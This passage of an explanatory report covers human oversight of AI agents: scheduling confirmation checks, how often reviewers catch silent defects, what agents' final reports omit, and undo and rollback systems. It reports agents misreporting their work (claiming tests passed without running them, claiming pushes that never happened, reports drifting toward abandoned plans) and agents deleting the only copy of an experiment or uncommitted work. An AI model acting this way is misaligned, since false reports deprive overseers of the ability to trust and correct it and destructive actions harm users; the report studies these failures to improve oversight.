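| t_diagnose(k) | The time the person needs to inspect step k when looking for the error |
| t_correct(m) | The time the person needs to explain how to fix step m |
| t_redo(k) | The time the agent needs to carry out step k again |
| V(s) | The expected remaining time once the steps up to s are verified, if the later checks are in the best places (the smallest T[s, k] over all k), with V(N) = 0 |

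The person always spends the confirmation time. If all the steps are right, the task continues from j. If step m is the first wrong one, the person inspects every step from i + 1 to m and explains the error. The agent then redoes steps m to j, and the task continues from m − 1, the last correct step. The equation leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under every schedule. A program solves the equation backwards from the final check, which is always present, and finds the best next check for each possible starting point.

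### How the best interval changes

For a long task with identical steps, the equation reduces to a simple calculation. If the person checks n steps after the last verified one, then on average

steps kept = p + p² + … + pⁿ

steps inspected = (1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻¹) − n·pⁿ

steps redone = n − steps kept

Zhou and colleagues simulated image editing with a 91% chance of getting each step right, 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. With a check every four steps, all four are right 69% of the time. On average, 3.18 steps are kept, 0.75 inspected and 0.82 redone. Supervision and rework therefore take 10 + 3 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.82 = 20.5 seconds per check, or 6.4 seconds for each step kept. Correction time is left out because every error needs correcting under any schedule. Changing the error rate and the redo time gives these costs per step kept:

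| Error rate per step | Time to redo a step | Check every step | Every 4 steps | Every 12 steps | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10 s | 12.3 s | 6.4 s | 10.6 s | 4 steps |
| 9% | 40 s | 15.2 s | 14.2 s | 33.1 s | 2 steps |
| 2% | 10 s | 10.5 s | 3.3 s | 2.7 s | 9 steps |
| 2% | 40 s | 11.1 s | 4.8 s | 6.8 s | 5 steps |

When the error rate e is small, a good approximation is

best interval ≈ √( 2·t_confirm / (e·(t_diagnose + t_redo)) )

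An agent that makes a quarter as many errors can therefore go about twice as long between checks.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a similar square-root rule for a system that redoes all the work since the last check when a check fails. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using 16-step chains of arithmetic with an error rate of about 4.9% per step. When a check took as many resources as one, four or 16 model calls, the interval they tested that used the fewest resources overall was four, eight or 16 steps respectively, as the rule predicted. But a program did the checking in that experiment, and it never missed an error.

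### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task, once under each schedule. The agent followed a script that fixed its speed for each kind of task. The researchers planted an error early, in the middle or late, at the same point under both schedules. Each participant also had one trial without an error.

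The model's schedule cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred the single check and two had no preference.

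Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Every trial in the time comparison contained one planted error. At the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. Other runs would contain several errors, which would favour the checks. The 13.54% reduction may therefore not match the average in actual use.

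Zhou and colleagues simulated confirming every step but did not test it with participants. In the simulations, checking very often or very rarely took longer than following the model's schedule. The simulations used the model's own assumptions about people and errors.

### Whether people notice the error

The model assumes that a person who checks a wrong result always recognises that it is wrong. If the person misses an error, the model still counts every step before the check as verified. Suppose a person overlooks a wrong date at step 3 and approves the work after step 4. If something looks wrong after step 8, the person starts searching at step 5 and won't find the cause.

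Users who check only the latest screen may miss a failure. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. Faster checking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new display helped people find errors sooner but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

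The effect of spacing on the catch rate is uncertain. Shorter stretches of work are easier to inspect, which favours frequent checks, but attention can fall over many prompts, as it appeared to do in Anthropic's coding study. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, so their experiment does not settle which effect is larger. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study with 48 participants, found that the form of oversight had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

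### Errors that cluster and errors that disappear

The equation allows a different error rate for each step, but the experiment used one rate per kind of task. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues gave four of 16 steps a success rate of 75%, and the solver placed more checks around them. Using this in practice requires knowing in advance which steps are risky. Even in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic chains, where every step was the same kind, error rates varied sharply between states.

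A step is also more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. In coding tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The model assumes an extreme form of this dependence, in which every state after an error counts as wrong until a person intervenes.

Agents often recover from errors without help, though. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in computer-use and web tasks, of which the agents resolved 725. They resolved 55% on a desktop benchmark and 33% on a set of web tasks. If half of all errors disappeared without causing any loss, the effective error rate would halve and the best interval between checks would grow by about 40%. However, agents can't recover from every error, and a check that comes too early interrupts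 work the agent would have repaired by itself.

Two papers give some reason to put more checks near the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge where the fault began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and the median was 18% of the way through the run. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) proves that the gaps between checks should never shrink if the agent drifts further from the user's intention after each check and later reviews are more burdensome. Neither result applies to a task whose riskiest step comes last.

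*Cadence* (2026) reports that when a model monitors a coding agent, the best interval between checks depends on how well the run is going. Requests for user confirmation could also adapt to the run, becoming less frequent after a series of correct steps and more frequent after an error.

### When a redone step comes out differently

In the model, a redone step has the same chance of success as the first attempt. At 91%, a step needs about 1.1 attempts on average (1/0.91). But that average can include both intermittent errors, which a second attempt will usually avoid, and errors that recur every time unless the person's correction removes the cause.

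Repeated failures are plausible because in 56 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again after returning to an earlier state. The equation includes the time a correction takes but omits its effect on accuracy, although a good correction can raise the chance of success above p and a vague one may leave it near zero.

A redo also replaces the steps after the wrong one. If step 3 is the first error and the check comes after step 8, the agent generates steps 3 to 8 again, and the new steps 4 to 8 may differ from those the person has just seen. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), 19% of pairs of agents running the same language model on the same task gave one right and one wrong answer. The confirmation model rightly requires another check after the redo. It also assumes that steps 1 and 2 stay exactly as the person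 verified them, so the system has to continue from a saved state instead of running them again. Because the agent in the experiment was scripted, the results don't show how much time a live model's variation would add.

### When one step cannot be undone

The model minimises time and does not account for irreversible harm. A wrong hotel booking and a misplaced object in an image count equally if they take the same time to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

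When a step cannot be undone, the agent must always stop just before it, however reliable the agent is, so that the person can verify the work so far and approve the exact action. Adding a large penalty to the equation would not be enough, because the equation places checks after the steps they cover. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a check after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". The stop divides the work into two separate tasks, and the time model can space the ordinary checks within each.

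Even a rough estimate of harm shows why asking for confirmation is worthwhile. Suppose that 2% of final messages are wrong, that each error does damage equal to an hour of work, and that the person catches half of the errors when asked to check. A check before sending then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 3,600 = 36 seconds and takes about 10. If an error could cause an irreversible loss, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, the system should ask for confirmation regardless of this calculation.

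A fixed schedule of confirmations can only protect steps that someone expects. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, of which 75% were irreversible and none was necessary for the task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. No plan would have listed that deletion, so the proposed action itself has to trigger the confirmation. Chen and colleagues recommend a confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope, and a check afterwards for low-risk steps. Such actions are hard to recognise, however. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found.

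### Longer intervals for better agents

The success rates of 30% to 60% that Zhou and colleagues cite for computer-use benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved greatly since. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of tasks on a revised version of OSWorld, one of those benchmarks, and the best system had completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

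Under the model, this lengthens the best interval between confirmations. If an agent completes 30% of ten-step tasks, its error rate per step is about 11%, and with the image-editing times it should ask every three or four steps. If it completes 86%, its error rate per step is about 1.5% and the best interval is about ten steps, which leaves only the check at the end.

Agents now also take on longer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and scores 72.6%. That score includes partial credit, so the share of tasks completed may be lower. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists a run with modified tasks and grading in which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when only complete success counted. Checking every ten steps in a 100-step task would still mean nine checks before the final one.

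## Reviewing the work after the agent has finished

When an agent works without interruption, a person confirms the work only at the end, by accepting or rejecting the result. The advantage over approving a plan or a preview is that the result already exists, so a new run can't replace it with something the person hasn't seen. But the person can still miss errors, because many leave nothing visibly broken.

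### Wrong code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that totals members' charges and refunds. In two tasks the agent's first version was correct. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

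Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. If only a fixed defect counts as caught, the remaining harm is 0.61h. The average depends heavily on the choice of defects. Across tasks, the rate ranged from 75% (nine of 12 people) for code that ignored refunds to 8% (one of 12) for code that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking.

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

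| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop came between the second and third rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed the defect. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that revealed a defect but did not understand what it meant.

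Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They had seen their results in between, and one said the results made them suspect a trap. In the later tasks they were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Reviewers at work seldom learn so quickly what they have missed, so 28% may be closer to ordinary practice. On the other hand, at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant.

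More skilled programmers did better. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### High confidence in wrong judgements

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager who asked reviewers how sure they were would learn little about whether a defect remained.

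Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded, but finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

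Kaufman and Murali (2026) found similar overconfidence in a narrower task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition does not hold. A language model had written each assertion to describe what a short function should return. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the wrong ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

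In the terms used for approval screens, this is a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The simplest screen in the ledger study had a d′ of 1.26, though the tasks were very different. The gap between correct and wrong assertions was widest for a function that finds the elements two lists share. For this function, 92% recognised the correct assertion as correct, but only 10% recognised the wrong one as wrong. The wrong assertion failed when an element appeared twice in the first list.

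Experience did not predict accuracy in this study. The agent experiment included few beginners and few advanced programmers, so the skill difference it found could be partly due to chance. Skill may also matter more when people can design their own tests than when they judge a single line.

### Vigilance after a visible failure

An obvious failure might make people more careful with the next result. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure renews people's attention and a single success is enough to relax it again.

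The 9.1% comes from six people. One more fix would have doubled it to 18%, and the difference would no longer be significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.14). Even if the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% interval is 0.2% to 41% for 1 of 11 and 29% to 71% for 12 of 24. Across all the tasks, participants fixed close to 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of a lasting increase in vigilance, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive.

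### Displays of the agent's steps

If reviewers often fail to look in the right place, a better display of what the agent did might direct them there. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues pursued this idea in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps alongside screenshots.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and reviewed the results with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the list of steps long and repetitive.

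The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary linked to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because a sensible sequence can hide one badly executed step.

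For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full list of steps and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new people each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. The published averages are enough to work out where the two extra correct judgements came from:

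| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate was 54% with either display, and the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. People found errors about 15% faster with the new display, though with so few participants this could be chance. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, possibly because the researchers prepared the new display from the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it.

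*HANSEL* (2026) describes a display that relies less on the agent's account. It reopens the web pages that support the answer, highlights the relevant passages and lets the reviewer use the pages directly. In a test with 14 people, half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit a correct answer of their own. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds on average with this display and 168 seconds with the full list of steps and source links. They submitted the right answer in 82% of trials with the display and 75% with the list. When the agent was wrong, those rates were 68% and 61%. Neither study was large enough to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. In the *HANSEL* test, the 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from about half to more than seven times the odds with the list.

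Confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants used the pages to check the answer, but others only confirmed that the agent had visited the places they expected.

### What the final report leaves out

Outside experiments, many reviewers start with the agent's message describing its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these messages with logs of what the agents did in 5,851 real coding sessions. The sessions come from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), and the collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. Developers contribute by installing a logging tool on public projects, so the collection mainly represents early adopters.

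The first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that the report does not mention:

omission = 1 − (actions the report refers to) / (all actions in the log)

A language model split each report into claims. Software then matched each claim to at most one action by looking for the same file name or command, and used the model when neither matched. On average, the reports omitted 90.6% of the actions.

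Much of this follows from how short the reports are. The median report contained four claims, and the median session contained 59 actions. Because each claim can match only one action, a report and session of those lengths would have an omission rate of at least 93%. A claim such as "I updated all 12 test files" would count as one action even though it describes 12.

The second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. A model saw only the report and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers scored the list with F1, which is 0 for no overlap with the log and 1 for a perfect match:

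F1 = 2 × (actions that match by type) / (actions in the list + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length limits this score too, since four correctly inferred actions against a log of 59 give 2 × 4 / 63, or 0.13. The score also ignores which file or command was involved, and no human readers took part.

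A third measure, the share of claims without support in the log, failed its validation. A person read the log for 99 claims and judged whether any action supported each one. The person found support for 36 claims and the model for 66. They agreed on only 56% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The omission figure also relies on some matches made by the same model. Because the model tended to give the agent too much credit, the researchers expect the true figure to be higher, if anything.

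### Should a report mention routine steps?

One objection to these figures is that a summary should leave out routine steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report of every action would be as long as the log. The display studies also support leaving steps out, since people found complete lists tiring and worked faster with selected evidence. Omission was also a weak warning sign, as it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

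A better test of a report is whether it includes the actions a reviewer would want to know about. Of the 355,942 tool calls in the sessions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions or forced pushes. Reports that listed all of these commands and nothing else would be valuable, even though they would omit 99.7% of actions. The study does not measure how often reports mentioned these commands. The pattern is also only a rough guide to harm, because it matches deleting a folder of temporary files but not sending an email to the wrong person.

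A report should be accurate even when it is brief. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. Another report described changes as pushed to the shared server, but the log contained no push. Nearly a third of the claims in the reports were about outcomes like these. To check such a claim, a reviewer needs to know which action, if any, verified the outcome.

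Developers complain about agents' false claims of progress. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, partly from the same collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although objections became less frequent overall.

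Agents corrected themselves in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, while in 91.5% they made the correction after the developer objected. This difference is partly due to the method, which counts a problem only if the developer complained about it and so can't measure how many problems developers missed. Hard-to-reverse damage occurred in 11 episodes (0.07%), including one in which an agent deleted uncommitted work.

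An incomplete explanation can also mislead. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, some assertions came with a plain-language comment, which did not improve accuracy overall. When the comment left out part of what the assertion checked, programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% without a comment, though that difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents' reports also leave things out, so they may reassure reviewers in the same way.

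### Reports that drift towards the plan

A report may describe what the agent intended to do instead of what it did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes the edit, but never runs the tests. Its report includes the edit and the planned test run, though the log has no record of that run.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by reducing the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types. With LCS for the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, and |R| for the length of the report, their index is

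drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

In the example, the plan contains both reported steps in order and the log contains one, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A language model extracted the plans. In validation on 50 passages checked by hand, its extractions reached an F1 of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, and the report resembled the plan more than the log in 38.7% of sessions. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). When agents had departed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work they had done.

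Part of this correlation is built into the index. Drift can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains any part of the report that matches the plan. The definition doesn't force drift to be positive when the plan and log differ widely, so the result for those sessions is better evidence. The comparison still ignores what each action was applied to, and it can't show why the reports drift.

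The agent's report can match the plan even when the work differs from both. A reviewer who approved the plan may then take the report as confirmation that the agent carried it out. The log or the changed files would be a more independent check.

### How developers spot-check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and relied mostly on review afterwards. Some were strict, including one who approved every line that would go into a larger system because colleagues would depend on knowing how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

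Many developers used shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and paid little attention to what the agent did next, although agents often depart from their plans. Others trusted code that passed its tests. This check is only as reliable as the tests, and every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed the tests supplied with the task. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for tests that covered everything the product should do.

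Spot checks were also common. One developer looked over the names and inputs of new functions before submitting code and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. Another checked that the agent's analysis had not skipped important files. Such checks can quickly find something missing or unnecessary, but they would probably not catch a wrong comparison inside a necessary function.

Developers tended to defer to the agent when they knew least about the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that "they looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers to the same request, although both can make the same error.

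These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, but the tasks have since grown. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. Developers in these sessions kept 65% of the code the agent produced, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The agents' code may have been better, or the developers may have checked it less closely.

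Several interviewed developers said that reading an agent's code was harder than reading their own. After the agent makes a correction, a developer may have to read the code again, because the agent may also have changed parts the developer had already accepted. A line-by-line comparison with the previous version limits the rereading to what changed. But it covers only the files, so it won't show a message the agent sent or a database record it altered.

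## Undoing actions and limiting damage

Rejecting an agent's finished work prevents harm only if someone can reverse what the agent has done. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed building agents around this condition. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code or commands that would produce it, so the agent should act first and the user should then accept or reject the outcome.

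Patil and colleagues propose checking the result of an agent's work instead of the process, which they compare to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that this doesn't suit every task, and that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. The proposal depends on undoing actions where possible and limiting the damage an agent can do with the rest.

### How GoEx reverses an action

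GoEx is software that runs an agent's actions. When the agent calls a web service, GoEx looks in a table for a call that reverses it. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. The model may get it wrong, but GoEx is designed to limit this to one mistake for each kind of call. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those calls. GoEx needs the reverse call's arguments as well as its name, because a call that deletes Slack messages, for example, may take the number of messages as an argument.

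For databases and files, GoEx lets the user choose between a reverse operation written by a model and a conventional mechanism. It tests the model's reverse operation in an isolated container, on a small imitation of the database that the model also writes. The conventional mechanism for databases is to hold a transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. This guarantees a clean reversal, but other users may have to wait. The conventional mechanism for files is Git, a version control system, which covers only one folder and its subfolders.

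To limit damage, GoEx gives the agent login details only for services that the user's request mentions, so a request to post on Slack does not give it the user's bank login. GoEx finds these services by searching the request for their names, so "don't post this on Slack" could also give the agent the Slack login. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a user can unsend an email only for a short time, and suggest that a user might let an agent read email but not send it. They did not measure how often the generated undo calls work.

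### Snapshots, staged changes and compensating actions

A snapshot is a copy of the old state, which the system restores if the user rejects a change. With a staged change, the system keeps the new version separate and applies it only after approval. A compensating action is a new action that counteracts an earlier one.

| | Snapshot | Staged change | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Copy the file, let the agent edit it, and restore the copy if needed | Let the agent edit a copy, and replace the original only after approval | Make a second edit that reverses the first |
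| Database update | Copy the database before the update, and restore the copy if needed | Hold the transaction open, then commit it or roll it back | Record the old values and write them back later |
| Sent email | Restore the sender's mailbox, which leaves the recipient's copy in place | Hold the email in an outbox, and delete it if the check fails | Send a correction |

Staging hides a change from other programs until the user approves it, after which the user can no longer undo it. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command line that changes files immediately but keeps the old versions. As long as there is disk space for these, users could reverse one command long afterwards and leave later ones in place. NaSh cannot reverse calls to outside services, so it would ask the user before making them. To limit interruptions, it would postpone such a call and run whatever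 code doesn't depend on it, so that one prompt could cover several calls.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with compensating actions. It takes snapshots of the files and running programs on the agent's machine. For a remote database, it wraps each update in a transaction that saves the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows changed. Suppose an agent raises a price from €20 to €25 and later to €30. To undo both updates, Planarian works backwards, restoring €25 and then €20. Undoing them in the original order would leave the price at €25.

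The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a note about the rollback, so, unlike the agent that paid twice, it doesn't lose track of what it did. Planarian added about 1% to completion time on system administration tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks. These tests measured speed by replaying recorded tool calls and did not involve users who had to notice a mistake. The prototype compensates only for database operations and refuses calls it can't compensate for. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

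### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

A system that relies on undo has to know in advance which actions it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a scale for this in November:

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
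| R2, compensable at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has a complete record of the old state, the agent's side can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A fixed program assigns each action's class based on the tool and its arguments, and treats any action that uses an unknown tool as R4.

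Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, the reviewed rating matched the draft in 75 cases and was stricter in 67. One source of disagreement was whether other people might see a change.

The researchers then replayed recorded benchmark runs to see where a gate based on the scale would have required approval. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. Requiring approval for every call that writes data would have produced 1,895 requests, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions. Only 119 of the 770 tasks the agent completed successfully would have gone through without an approval request.

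The gate did better than the simpler rule against attacks. It would have prompted the user in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while the simpler rule would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible data leaks, even when the agent was only fetching a page. Waghmare and Sufi did not test how users would have answered.

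### Holding outside effects until a check passes

A wrong email is easy to cancel before it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into a private copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as it works. Messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox. Like the monitor in the ledger study, Cordon records which earlier results each change or message came from. It checks everything together before releasing anything, so it can hold back a Slack message that draws on logs containing a secret access key, even if the message doesn't quote the key exactly.

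Chen and colleagues built 45 risky multi-step workflows. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the workflows covered only five kinds of risk, and the test defined violations by the same rules that Cordon enforces, which favours Cordon. Cordon did not lower the success rate on two sets of ordinary tasks, but the paper gives no false alarm rate. When users approved every request, the average risky task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

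In a separate test, scripted agents made five kinds of mistake, three times each. After Cordon's rollback, work could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command failed in all 15, typically leaving 73 differences behind, because it doesn't remove new files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials and failed in the three where the agent had changed file permissions. GoEx uses Git, so it may restore less than users expect.

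Delayed release doesn't suit every task. An agent that needs a reply to its email can't continue until the email has gone out. Cordon also can't hold back effects that bypass it. Once it has released a message, it can only keep a record to help with repairs.

### Undo that erases later work

Restoring an old state can destroy later work. Suppose an agent changes one paragraph of a document and a colleague then improves another. Restoring the saved document removes both changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, this happened every time. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed only the agent's change. When both changes affected the same line, a person had to decide.

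The same problem occurred with Git and databases. When a colleague added a commit (a saved set of changes) after the agent's, the command to undo the latest commit removed the colleague's and kept the agent's. In another test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row.

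*EvoUndo* (2026) compared ways to undo one change to an agent's software while keeping a later one, using 300 tasks. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched worked on all 300 tasks when the later change affected a different part of the software, and on 159 (53%) when it affected the same part. The paper's own method, in which a language model writes the undo program in advance, worked on 243 and 131 tasks respectively. This is a reason to restore recorded values rather than use generated undo calls when a system can save those values.

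Version numbers can show that a file has changed since the agent edited it, but some conflicts are harder to detect. If an agent installs a software package and the user later installs another that depends on it, removing the first breaks the second without any file conflict. Gyawali and colleagues leave such cases to the user.

### Effects that outlast the undo

Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it, and restoring a backup doesn't retrieve data that an outsider has copied. A refund, however, may return most of the money from a payment. Kang and colleagues' guard blocks calls that lack a good enough undo. To account for what an undo can't recover, they rate each kind of loss, such as a cancellation fee, from 0 to 1. Even with full confidence in the undo, the guard blocks a call if the loss rating exceeds 0.2. A cancellation fee gets the same rating on a €20 booking as on a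 €20,000 one. An undo with several steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

Undoing an action also depends on someone noticing the error in time. Gyawali and colleagues expect people to notice an agent's errors later than their own, because they know less about what the agent's commands did. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the visible failure typically appeared about two thirds of the run's length after the original fault.

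Many undo features work only for a limited time. Replit, which makes a coding agent, offers seven days of history for live databases on one of its plans, according to its help page *Data recovery*. If users had a constant chance of noticing an error each day and took five days on average, they would notice about 75% of errors within the seven days (1 − exp(−7/5)) and the rest too late to undo them from that history.

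An undo button can mislead users if it restores only part of what the agent changed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that previews which steps the system would reverse and marks the effects it can't reverse. Rollback mechanisms are still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found one in only 27 of 435 works.

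### The DataTalks.Club deletion

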